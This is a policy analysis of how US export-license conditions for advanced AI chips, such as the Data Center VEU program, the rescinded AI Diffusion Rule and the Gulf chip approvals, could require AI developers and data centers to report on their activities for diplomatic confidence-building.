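# Export license conditions as a means of making AI developers report and behave

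## How an export license works and why it might bind AI companies

An export license is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular buyer abroad for a particular use. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues these licenses for "dual-use" goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. These include the chips that train and run advanced AI models. BIS can attach conditions to a license, such as requiring a foreign data center to guard the chips, screen its customers or submit reports. Since 2024, the US government has used such conditions to shape how data centers, cloud companies and AI developers behave.

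Governments usually use export licenses to keep chips away from adversaries, but the same power might also serve diplomacy. Two states building powerful AI each have reason to fear what the other is doing in secret. Diplomats have long eased such fears with confidence-building measures. These are steps, often exchanges of information, that reduce states' suspicion of hidden or hostile activity. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other states agreed to announce military maneuvers of more than 25,000 troops three weeks ahead. A government can easily keep such a promise because it controls its army and knows where its troops are. But in the United States, private companies build the leading AI models. The government does not automatically know what they are training, and it cannot promise a rival a truthful account unless it has the legal power to make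 the companies give one.

Congress could create that leverage over AI companies with a new statute. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) argues that it will have to if Washington means to treat frontier models as national-security assets. Export law offers a faster route because it is already in force, gives BIS wide discretion, and lets BIS refuse licenses that the companies want.

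### The statute and the regulations

BIS draws its power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The section codified as *Authority of the President* directs the President to control exports of items under US jurisdiction, and it covers both American and foreign persons. It also covers reexports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, so the law still applies to a chip after it has left the United States.

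The next section lets the Secretary of Commerce require licenses, impose conditions on US and foreign persons, suspend or revoke a license, and create exceptions. The Secretary may also require and obtain such information from US and foreign persons "as is necessary to carry out this subchapter". This power matters a good deal for any disclosure scheme, and the quoted words tie it to the purposes of export control.

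BIS implements the statute through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which list the items that need a license and the destinations, users and uses for which they need one. It can change these rules quickly. Most US agencies must publish a draft and take comments before a rule binds anyone, but ECRA exempts BIS from that step. BIS noted this exemption in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule that took effect the day it was published.

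### Classifying a chip

An exporter first works out how the item is classified. Each entry on the control list has a classification number, and the one for powerful AI chips is 3A090. An exporter who is unsure can ask BIS, which promises to answer within 14 days. The list covers more than hardware. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a plan for worldwide licensing of AI chips that BIS never enforced, added an entry for certain model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone who has them to run a copy. BIS removed that entry in November 2026.

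For chips, classification turns mainly on a measure of computing power called total processing performance, or TPP. The definition stands in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and neural networks consist mostly of these steps. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet. Bit length is the number of bits in the longest number being multiplied.

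Nvidia's H200, a chip widely used in AI data centers, shows how the sum goes. Nvidia advertises roughly 1,980 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a technique that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. The rule counts only dense calculations, which halves the speed to about 990 trillion. Multiplying 990 by 16 bits gives a TPP of about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers the chip runs twice as fast and each number is half as long, so the result is the same. (Where the results differ, the exporter must use the highest.)

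The 2023 rule set the main threshold at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, and the H200's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 can also fall under 3A090.a, the stricter half of the entry, if its performance per square millimeter of silicon is high enough.

### Destination, user and use

Classification alone does not settle whether the exporter needs a license. That also depends on three other checks, which BIS tightened in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a license to export advanced chips to three groups of countries. One is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because it saw a risk that chips sent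 there would be passed on to other countries.

The second check concerns the user. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that an exporter needs a license to sell to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the company operates. An exporter therefore needs a license to sell to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Norway.

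Finally, an export can require a license because of how the chips will be used. Suppose a Norwegian company owns the data center in Norway, so neither the location nor the owner triggers the requirement. The exporter still needs a license if it knows that the data center will supply more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. That is about 760 H200s, at 15,800 TPP each. BIS (2026) announced this part of the rule as a measure on "super intelligence (SI)" chips. Official US documents have used the term SI in place of AI since Executive Order 14434.

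If none of the checks shows that the sale needs a license, the exporter can ship. If one does, an exception may still apply. The 2023 rule made one available for powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centers. Exceptions can also impose duties. For example, a buyer headquartered in the US is exempt from the new license requirement for Malaysia or Brazil only if the exporter reports the transaction.

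### The decision

Everyone else must apply. BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* (Part 750 of the EAR) describes the review. BIS examines the item, its use, the reliability of every party and any intelligence it has, and it may send someone to check on the buyer. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application. They have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial, and if they disagree, the dispute can go through three interagency bodies to the President. The whole process is limited to 90 days, not counting certain delays, such as waiting for a foreign government's promises about how the buyer will use the items.

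BIS reviews most applications to sell advanced chips to China under a presumption of denial. In January 2026 it moved the H200 and comparable chips to case-by-case review, provided that the exporter supplies certain certifications. For example, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the applicant must list the customers in China and certain other places who would use them remotely. An applicant may therefore have to disclose a fair amount before it receives a license.

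When BIS intends to deny a license, it writes to the applicant with its reasons and any changes that would make it reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to respond. BIS can also ask an applicant to accept proposed conditions, and the process allows time to get the foreign parties to agree to modifications. Licensing therefore involves a good deal of bargaining, and a company that ends up with a reporting duty may well have accepted it to get a sale approved.

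### What a condition is and whom it binds

BIS's *Standard License Condition FAQs* (2014) define a condition as a requirement on the parties to the transaction, which is narrower than the everyday sense of any limit on a license. A party that breaks a condition violates the EAR and risks administrative or criminal penalties. A rider looks similar on the page but contains only explanations or reminders.

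Many familiar limits need no condition because they follow from the scope of the license. Since December 2014, every BIS license has carried a standard sentence that limits the permission to the items, uses and parties in the application. An exporter who never mentioned a military use has no permission for one, so BIS largely stopped writing "no military end use" on licenses. If BIS wants an exporter to do something, however, it has to require it separately, and a condition is one way to do so. For example, nothing in an ordinary application obliges a data center to tell the US government every year who has rented its chips.

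The exporter usually holds the license and is responsible for all its terms, except those that BIS directs at another party, such as the consignee, which receives the shipment, or the end user, which ultimately uses the items. The exporter must tell each party in writing which conditions apply to it and, where the license requires it, collect a written acknowledgment. BIS gives a report by the ultimate consignee as an example of a condition that only the consignee can fulfil. A foreign data center may therefore learn of its duties to the US government from its chip supplier.

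License conditions can change or end. A license normally runs for four years, and BIS may revise, suspend or revoke it without notice. A false statement in the application voids it from the day of issue. Conditions can also lapse when BIS relaxes its rules. Once an item no longer needs a license, or qualifies for an exception, the exporter and the foreign buyer are generally free of the conditions they accepted earlier, though they are still liable for past violations. The regulations continue to apply to the item itself.

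### Exports without a shipment, orders by letter, approval in advance

Under the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export. BIS treats this "deemed export" as an export to that person's home country. An American company may therefore need a license before it shows controlled technology to one of its own foreign engineers. Such licenses already involve compulsory reporting. *New BIS Export License Conditions*, advice to employers from the law firm Procopio, describes an annual report to BIS and suggests that companies keep a running record of the immigration status, employment and technology exposure of the employees concerned.

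Remote access means using a chip or model over a network without receiving the hardware or the weights. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 that providing cloud computing was not subject to the EAR, and it repeated that view in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. The November 2026 rule formally keeps the old interpretation but narrows it by regulating the sale of chips to data centers that rent them out for remote access.

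BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed letter", which immediately requires the company to have a license for a given item or transaction. This authority comes from the Secretary's statutory power to inform persons "individually by specific notice". BIS has used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein describes them when explaining the likely legal basis of the June 2026 order that made Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, withdraw its two newest models.

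A validated end user (VEU) is a foreign buyer that BIS has approved in advance. US exporters can ship listed items to a VEU under one general authorization instead of many individual licenses (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Export License Exception Expanded*). BIS reviews the buyer once, at the start, and later shipments go faster. In October 2024, BIS introduced the Data Center VEU, which extends this approval to data centers that house advanced AI chips. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host country's government would also have to assure the US government that the technology would be safe there.

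### The argument for disclosure through licensing

In that last arrangement, a foreign government assures the United States about what happens inside a data center. The diplomatic use of export licensing would reverse the direction of the assurance. The United States, or any state with similar control over something AI companies need, would require the companies to report truthfully as a condition of export permission. It would then pass the reports to a rival state or use them as the basis for its own assurance to that state.

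The conclusion is that a government could credibly promise a rival truthful disclosures about companies it does not own. It depends on six premises, but could partly survive the failure of some of them. If the license conditions reached only four of the five leading developers, the government could still make an honest promise about those four. But if the government had no right to share the companies' reports or vouch for them, the reports would be of no use to the rival, however accurate they were.

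1. A government can make export permission conditional on disclosure. The duty may sit in an individual license, in a general rule or exception, or in an approval such as VEU status.

2. The conditions reach the developers that matter. These are the companies that train the most capable models, whether or not they ever apply for an export license themselves.

3. The reports contain what a rival wants to know. A rival might ask how large the current training runs are, what unreleased models can do, or whether the armed forces are using them.

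4. The government finds breaches and punishes them, often and heavily enough that a company expects to lose more by a false report than by a true one.

5. The government may lawfully share the contents of the reports or vouch for them. To vouch is to tell the rival that officials have checked a statement and found it true, without handing over the documents behind it.

6. The rival has reason to believe that the arrangement will last, through changes of rule and of administration, for long enough to be worth planning around.

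## Security and reporting conditions written into general rules

The premise that a government can make export permission depend on disclosure is the easiest of the six to check, because BIS has published conditions that do this. It wrote a set for foreign data centers in October 2024 and expanded them three months later in the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS built both on an approval program it had run since 2007, mostly for factories.

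### The 2007 program for trusted buyers

The original validated end-user (VEU) program covered only China and India. As of October 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) listed ten companies in China and one in India. Three entries, for Applied Materials, Lam Research and a Boeing composites plant in Tianjin, date from October 2007. BIS specified the items and addresses for each company. The Boeing plant could receive certain machine tools only if they were accurate to no better than 13 microns. Samsung's memory-chip factory in Xi'an could receive nearly everything it needed except extreme-ultraviolet equipment. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) later removed Samsung and two other chipmakers from the list.

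Buyers approved as validated end-users (VEUs) had few continuing duties. They certified how they would use the items (in China, only for civil purposes), kept records, and agreed to let US officials visit. Only companies that shipped items to a VEU from a third country had to file regular reports. These were annual and gave quantities, values and destinations.

### What a data center had to tell BIS in 2024

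BIS asked much more of data centers than of factories, because a data center's owner can use its chips for almost anything, or rent them to someone who will, while a factory that buys an etching machine will probably use it for etching. Under the October 2024 rule, a data center could apply for VEU status in any country outside Country Group D:5 to which exports of advanced chips required a license. BIS expected about ten applications.

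The applicant had to describe its owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any dealings with governments or armed forces. It had to disclose business ties with anyone on BIS's Entity List, which names foreign parties subject to special license requirements. It also had to list its current and potential customers, unless the law or exceptional circumstances prevented this.

Much of the application concerned security. For each site, the company had to explain how it guarded the building and the network, which employees could enter or log in, and how it would investigate and report incidents. It needed a plan to keep Chinese equipment and vendors out of its supply chain. It also had to submit a "technology control plan" stating how much computing power each end use required. A government curious about AI development may have learned more from this plan than from anything else in the file,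 since it could have shown how much computing power was meant for training models and how much for running them.

Someone with authority to bind the company had to sign a statement accepting the conditions, including on-site reviews by US officials. BIS treated the application as a continuing representation, so the company had to report any material change promptly, even while BIS was considering the request.

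A committee of the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State then decided, after considering the applicant, the host country's export controls and the host government's assurances. An approval came as a letter with conditions fitted to the risk. BIS's examples of conditions were barring people who work for countries of concern, admitting US inspectors, and not supplying such countries with computing power "above prohibited thresholds". The rule set no figure for those thresholds.

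Once approved, a data center had to report every six months, by January 15 and July 15. The report was to cover, "as appropriate":

- the controlled items in its inventory
- when they arrived and who received them
- how it was using its computing power
- its current customers and how each was using the service.

BIS could ask to see the underlying records, check them on site, and revise, suspend or revoke the approval. The reports on use came closer to covering AI development than anything BIS required in the later rule. If an AI developer had rented 20,000 chips from an approved data center, BIS would have received its name and some account of what it was doing twice a year. The rule did not specify how detailed that account had to be, and "training language models" might have been enough.

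### The AI Diffusion Rule and its three groups of countries

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* appeared on January 15, 2025, five days before the Biden administration left office. It required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world. BIS justified this breadth partly by saying that licensing every destination would let it attach conditions even to low-risk sales and would give the government "visibility into the locations, end users, and end uses" of the chips.

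In practice, most buyers would have relied on exceptions and allowances, which depended on where the buyer was and where its ultimate parent had its headquarters.

The most favored group consisted of the United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company based in one of these places could receive chips there without a license if it signed a certification promising not to pass the chips to companies outside the group or rent such companies enough computing power to train the most advanced models. The exporter had to send BIS this certification only if the buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H200s.

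For D:5 countries and Macau, BIS left the existing presumption of denial in place.

All other countries were in a middle tier, where the rules depended on the size of the order. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H200s) without a license. It had to certify that it was within the limit, and the exporter had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP (roughly 200 chips). Larger orders needed a license, which BIS would presume to approve until the country's total for 2025 through 2027 reached 790 million TPP (50,000 H200s). Once the country reached that total, BIS would deny further applications.

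A government could double its country's allowance by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. Applicants that wanted the higher allowance were supposed to name foreign government officials whom BIS could approach. The rule thus gave companies a reason to press their governments to give that assurance.

### Universal and national approval

Companies that wanted more than this could apply for one of two new forms of Data Center VEU.

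Universal VEU status (UVEU) was open to companies headquartered in the favored countries, including the large American cloud providers. One approval covered data centers in every country outside D:5 and Macau, but the company could place no more than 25 percent of its computing power outside the favored countries, and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside them. An American company also had to keep at least half its computing power in the United States. If it owned the equivalent of a million H200s, it could install up to 500,000 abroad, including up to 250,000 in middle-group countries, with at most 70,000 in any one of them.

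National VEU status (NVEU) covered a single country and limited each company to 633 million TPP in the first quarter of 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027. The limit counted only currently installed chips, so chips that broke or that the company sold no longer used up the allowance. BIS chose the figures to keep each cluster about twelve months, or one generation, behind the size it thought necessary to train the most advanced models.

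The two forms also differed in what BIS could demand. BIS could impose additional requirements on an NVEU, depending on the risks in its location. For a UVEU, it committed to adding no requirements beyond the published guidelines when it granted the application. BIS would therefore have had to change the rule before it could make approval conditional on an American cloud company describing its training runs.

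### The security standards

The guidelines, set out in a long supplement to the regulations, required data centers to meet standards consistent with FedRAMP High, the strictest level that the US government uses for unclassified cloud services, plus several additional controls. An accredited outside assessor had to attest to compliance every year. Among other requirements, the server core could have no windows, and the site needed either a roving guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response. The operator also needed procedures to stop anyone from seizing the chips.

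A data center had to deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a D:5 country. People who had worked for companies headquartered in those countries needed extra vetting. The company running the data center could have no ties, including joint research, to the military end users defined in the export rules. It also had to report any Chinese investment in it, except very small stakes if it was a listed company.

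To protect model weights, the operator had to set and enforce a maximum output rate for every interface through which someone could reach them. If the full weights could leak out in six months or less at that rate, the interface had to be narrow and well defined, such as one that accepts a question and returns an answer. One terabyte of weights would leak out in six months at about 63 kilobytes per second. A busy chatbot service could well exceed that rate in total, so the operator would have had to secure it against attempts to reconstruct the model from its outputs.

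### The control on model weights

The rule also required a license to export certain model weights. BIS created control-list entry 4E091 to cover closed-weight models, whose developers have not published the weights, trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations. BIS used the amount of computation as a stand-in for capability but acknowledged that better measures might appear. It applied a presumption of denial to license applications for exports to companies based outside the favored group.

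The threshold could rise as open-weight models improved, because BIS exempted any closed model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best open-weight model. BIS reasoned that nobody would have reason to steal a model weaker than one they could download. Developers could also adapt open models freely, as long as the added training stayed below 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the total, whichever was higher.

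The control also applied abroad. If a French company had trained a model above the threshold in France on chips made with US technology, the weights would have come under US export law. BIS also warned cloud companies in the United States that if they trained a covered model for the US subsidiary of, say, an Indian company, they should ask whether the customer intended to send the weights to its home country.

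The exceptions affected disclosure more than the control itself did. A favored-group company could move its weights to a data center in any country outside D:5 and Macau without a license if the site met the main security standards. BIS required certifications for chips under this exception but not for weights. An American developer could therefore have trained a model in Texas and copied it to a server in London without reporting either event. Permanent employees of favored-group companies were also exempt from the deemed-export requirement, so employing foreign engineers in permanent positions would not have required the developer to deal with BIS either. The developer would have dealt with BIS over the model only if it applied for a license or asked BIS to confirm that the control did not apply.

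### A cluster in India

Suppose an Indian cloud company had wanted to build a cluster of 100,000 H200s in India, which was in the middle group. At 15,800 TPP per chip, it needed room for 1.58 billion TPP. The rule offered these allowances:

| Route | Limit in TPP | H200s | Who shares it |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Small-order exception | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 a year | One buyer |
| Individual licenses, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | All such buyers in India |
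| The same, with Indian government assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 | All such buyers in India |
| NVEU, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | One company |
| NVEU, fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.5825 billion | 100,200 | One company |
| NVEU, fourth quarter of 2026 | 4.27275 billion | 270,400 | One company |
| NVEU, 2027 | 5.064 billion | 320,500 | One company |

Individual licenses would have worked only if India's government had secured the maximum increase and no other Indian company had wanted a license. As an NVEU, the company could have filled the cluster by the end of 2025 and would have stopped drawing on the national allowance. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that VEUs and countries had separate allocations, so one large approval would not have used up the chips available to everyone else.

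An American company with UVEU status could have put only 7 percent of its computing power in India, so it would have needed the equivalent of more than 1.4 million H200s in total before it could install 100,000 there.

The Indian company's application would have included its customer list and the security plans already required in 2024. It also had to show that it could verify that the chips had stayed in India. BIS suggested measuring how long a signal takes to travel between a chip and a nearby secure server, since a chip in another country would usually answer more slowly. The two governments would probably have had to reach an arrangement as well. (One passage of the rule made this a requirement for every NVEU, while another said only that the United States might seek assurances.)

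Once the chips were installed, the company could have rented them out for most purposes, but it would have needed BIS's permission to train a model above the 4E091 threshold on them, even for an American customer. It also could not have stored such a model's weights in a data center that it both owned and operated in India.

Its reporting calendar would have looked like this:

- **January 15 and July 15:** its inventory of controlled items, the dates they arrived and a list of current customers.
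- **February 1 and August 1:** a full count of chips by facility, covering its parents and subsidiaries too, with any that it had lost, damaged, moved or resold.
- **Every year:** the outside assessor's security attestation, available to BIS.
- **Within 30 days:** any theft, loss or tampering during shipment.
- **Whenever it happened:** any failure to meet a requirement.

The company also had to keep its records for five years, hand them over on request and cooperate with audits. It could have lost its VEU status, future chip allocations and export licenses for a serious breach. If either government had ended the arrangement between them, BIS could have revoked the approval even if the company had done nothing wrong.

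### What the government would have learned

BIS would have learned a great deal about where computing power was and who owned it:

- The number and type of advanced chips that each approved company held, including those it had received but not yet installed.
- The company's total computing power everywhere outside D:5 and Macau. For an American UVEU this included its data centers in the United States, which BIS needed to know about in order to apply the percentage limits.
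- Plans to expand. A UVEU had to give 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a new data center, and 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries.
- The names of an NVEU's customers.
- Joint ventures with Chinese companies, most Chinese investment, and lapses in security.

In exchange for permission to build abroad, American companies would have told BIS how much computing power they had at home. That total would help a rival state estimate how quickly American developers could train new models.

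The regular reports would have omitted most of what happened on the chips:

- The size, timing and purpose of training runs.
- What unreleased models could do, and the results of any safety tests.
- New training methods or other research findings.
- The work of a developer that rented its chips. It might appear as a name on an NVEU's customer list, but UVEUs did not have to file such lists.
- Whether the US armed forces were using a model. BIS asked about ties to the militaries of D:5 countries.

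BIS had narrowed this part of the reports. The October 2024 rule required data centers to report how they and their customers were using computing power, but the January 2025 revision dropped both requirements and kept the customer list only for NVEUs. Chip counts are a poor substitute for this information. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, the 100,000 H200s in the Indian example could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month. The reports would have shown that the company could train a covered model, but not whether it had.

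Data centers had to log how customers used their systems, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could demand records connected with the conditions. These records would have let the government investigate a suspicion, and perhaps confirm it, at least at approved sites. They would have been a weaker basis for regular statements to another state, because BIS would have had to decide what to look for and then go through the logs.

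### Objections and replies

Chip sellers and the governments of countries that wanted chips resisted the rule. According to the law firm O'Melveny, BIS later cited industry's concerns that the restrictions would suppress innovation and hinder access to global markets, and that they were hurting diplomacy in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe. Kharon, which supplies data for sanctions and trade compliance, quotes BIS as saying that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status".

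BIS had anticipated much of this in January. It argued that Chinese companies were already buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls, and that thieves could copy stolen model weights and send them anywhere instantly. Small orders needed no license, customers everywhere could still use American models over the internet, and the published allowances gave companies three years to plan. A country could also raise its allowance by giving assurances.

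These replies answer the complaint about ordinary commerce better than the complaint about status. BIS put only ten of the European Union's 27 members in the favored group and left out Poland and Portugal, both NATO allies. A middle-group country could secure more chips, but the rule set out no procedure for it to join the favored group. The rule was also designed to keep that country's own cloud companies about a year behind. A government that hoped to host the training of leading models therefore had good reason to object, no matter how many chips its hospitals and banks could buy.

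BIS said less about the cost of compliance. It estimated that the rule would produce 800 additional submissions, and its standard figure for an electronic application was 29.6 minutes. That may be a fair estimate for filling in the form, but it excludes the cost of bringing a data center up to FedRAMP High, vetting its staff or replacing its Chinese network equipment.

Companies and governments objected mainly to limits on who could buy chips and how many, not to reporting. The episode therefore offers little evidence on whether they would have accepted the same reports in exchange for easier access.

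### From non-enforcement to repeal

Companies were due to start complying with the rule on May 15, 2025, and with its main security standards on January 15, 2026. On May 13, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told BIS officials not to enforce it. According to a law firm's account on Mondaq, the announcement followed considerable pushback from US allies and the domestic AI industry. BIS promised a replacement and, on the same day, issued three guidance documents about chips and Chinese companies.

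The rule itself stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. BIS's spring 2025 agenda listed a plan to rescind only "portions" of it, and in February 2026 the agency sent a final rule on the subject to the White House budget office, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). The security guidelines for data centers were still formally in force in late August 2026, when CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* reproduced them from the current regulations.

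This left companies unsure which duties they could ignore. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, to determine whether the press release that suspended the rule was a rule too, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In 2026 BIS issued guidance to clear up part of the confusion. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that non-enforcement had never covered sales to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, because the license requirement for those sales was older than the AI Diffusion Rule. The same guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centers keep using chips they already had. Baker McKenzie noted that BIS did not define the term.

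The suspension also affected cloud services. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* argues that the 4E091 entry had limited American cloud companies' ability to train advanced models for Chinese customers, and that dropping it reopened a loophole. BIS addressed remote access again in its November 2026 rule.

The same rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), completed the repeal by removing the worldwide license requirement, the 4E091 entry and several of the license exceptions. Morrison Foerster points out that BIS kept an exception for companies that develop, make or store chips, and also kept its worldwide jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with US technology.

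The dates matter to a state deciding whether to rely on American export conditions, because one administration published a three-year schedule and the next suspended it four months later with a press release. Nobody had yet filed any of the half-yearly reports due under the schedule, so the government never learned whether they would have been accurate.

### What remains of the Data Center VEU

The status of the 2024 Data Center VEU program is less clear, because neither BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of the rule's main changes mentions the program. BIS described the repeal as undoing what the AI Diffusion Rule had introduced, and the Data Center VEU came from a separate, earlier rule. The program therefore most likely survives in its October 2024 form, with the half-yearly reports on customers and their use of computing power. The repeal would have removed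 the universal and national versions, the caps and the long security supplement, which the AI Diffusion Rule created.

If so, the program could now cover more places than it did before January 2025. It applies to destinations outside D:5 where advanced chips need a license, and the November 2026 rule added five countries to that group.

BIS does not appear to have approved a data center under either version. In October 2024, its list of approved companies contained only holders of the older, general status, and the change BIS made in 2025 was to remove the three chipmakers in China. BIS had also promised a public tally of how much of its allowance each country had used. The page for that tally is dated January 15, 2025, the day the AI Diffusion Rule appeared in the Federal Register. Large data centers in the Gulf later gained access to advanced chips through deals that their governments and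 companies negotiated with Washington.

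## Conditions negotiated deal by deal in the Gulf

The AI Diffusion Rule set out publicly what BIS would have required of foreign data centers. Much less is publicly known about what the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia promised in return for their chips, because they and their companies negotiated with Washington in private. The three governments have published little more than the number of chips, the sums invested and a few phrases about security.

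### Microsoft, G42 and Huawei

An early deal involved G42, an Abu Dhabi AI and cloud company. According to Fortune (2023), its chair and controlling shareholder was Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, so a deal with G42 was close to a deal with the state.

G42 had bought servers and other data center equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company under US export restrictions. Fortune (2023) reported that December that one G42 executive said the company was working with Microsoft to replace its Chinese hardware, and that its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said it would phase out purchases from Huawei.

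In April 2024, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and the two companies gave the American and Emirati governments security assurances in a binding agreement. Neither company appears to have published the text. According to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Welcomes Industry Dialogue*, an executive at Core42, G42's cloud subsidiary, thanked BIS for the cooperation that had allowed this and other American deals to go ahead.

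G42 agreed to drop Huawei, a major supplier, before it had permission to buy the best American chips in quantity. This is fairly good evidence that the prospect of American technology can change how a foreign company behaves. The promise was also easy to check, because a visitor can see whether a rack holds Huawei servers. A false statement about what a company is training would be much harder to detect.

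### The agreements of May 2025

President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, the same week his administration announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule. The United States and the UAE signed a framework for cooperation on AI and announced a 5-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American companies would operate the data centers. The UAE promised to match the investment with spending on AI infrastructure in the United States. BIS later cited this commitment when it relaxed the controls further (*Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026). Saudi Arabia also signed AI infrastructure deals during the trip.

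David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, defended this approach as a way to stop offending friendly countries. In remarks reported by The National (2025), he said the United States already had hostile relations with Iran on one side of the Persian Gulf and asked whether it had to "alienate everybody". Supporters of the UAE deal also pointed to its security guarantees against misuse of the chips.

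The two sides had not settled who could own the chips. By October, the administration had agreed to let a limited set of companies export Nvidia chips to the UAE and had reportedly left G42 out. G42 responded that it could both own the most advanced chips and house them safely, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). Ownership matters to BIS because it can punish an American operator at home, whereas its main threat against a foreign owner is to withhold the next shipment.

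### The November 2025 approvals

G42 got its own approval on November 19, 2025, during the Saudi crown prince's visit to Washington. The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, Nvidia's most advanced product at the time.

This allowance was large by the standards of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the administration had dropped. Nvidia rates a GB300 processor at roughly 15,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 60,000, so 35,000 of them have a total TPP of about 2.1 billion. The rule would have let a company with national approval hold 1.58 billion by the end of 2025.

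The approvals were small, however, compared with the Gulf's ambitions. In a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, Mohammed Soliman estimated that a gigawatt of capacity requires roughly 500,000 chips, so each approval, for 35,000 chips, covered about 70 megawatts. On the day of the announcement, Humain also unveiled a plan to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips for data centers in Saudi Arabia and the United States, according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia*. A company that wants many more chips than it has permission to buy has a strong reason to keep its promises, so approving chips in stages may do more to enforce the terms than any fine BIS could impose abroad.

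In two sentences on those terms, the Commerce Department said that the approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and that BIS was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance. The wording suggests that BIS had not settled all the details when it announced the approvals. However, Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, wrote that his company had received "the full export control approvals", according to Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN*.

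More is public about the investment commitments. The UAE had pledged in March 2025 to spend $1.4 trillion in the United States, and Saudi Arabia raised its pledge from $600 billion to $1 trillion the day before the approvals. Xiao said G42 would continue to match in the United States whatever it built in the UAE. The American and Saudi foreign ministers also signed a Strategic AI Partnership that week, covering investment, chips, infrastructure and AI applications.

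Less is public about who runs the sites and uses the chips. G42 said the approval would speed up Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster it was building with OpenAI, Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank. Nobody has published a list of permitted customers or the rules for admitting them.

The reporting terms are the least clear. BIS presumably receives the reports, since it promised to monitor compliance, but the US government has not said how often they are due, whether they cover customers and workloads as well as chips, or whether the Emirati and Saudi governments see them.

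### G42's compliance scheme

G42 said in November that it would run the new chips inside its Regulated Technology Environment, a secure computing system it had developed with guidance from both governments. It later said that it restricts who can enter or log in, screens its staff, keeps regulated equipment apart from the rest, and continuously monitors and logs activity. It based these controls partly on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's standard catalog of security measures.

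That announcement, in February 2026, also set out a more ambitious plan, the Assurance Compute Framework. G42 wanted to build a "common operating picture" that would continuously show where each advanced American chip was, who controlled it and whether its use was authorized. It also planned to cryptographically track the use of computing power, down to the level of the "token". G42 did not define "token", but in language models it means a short piece of text. A count of tokens would show how heavily someone was using a model but not what they were using it for.

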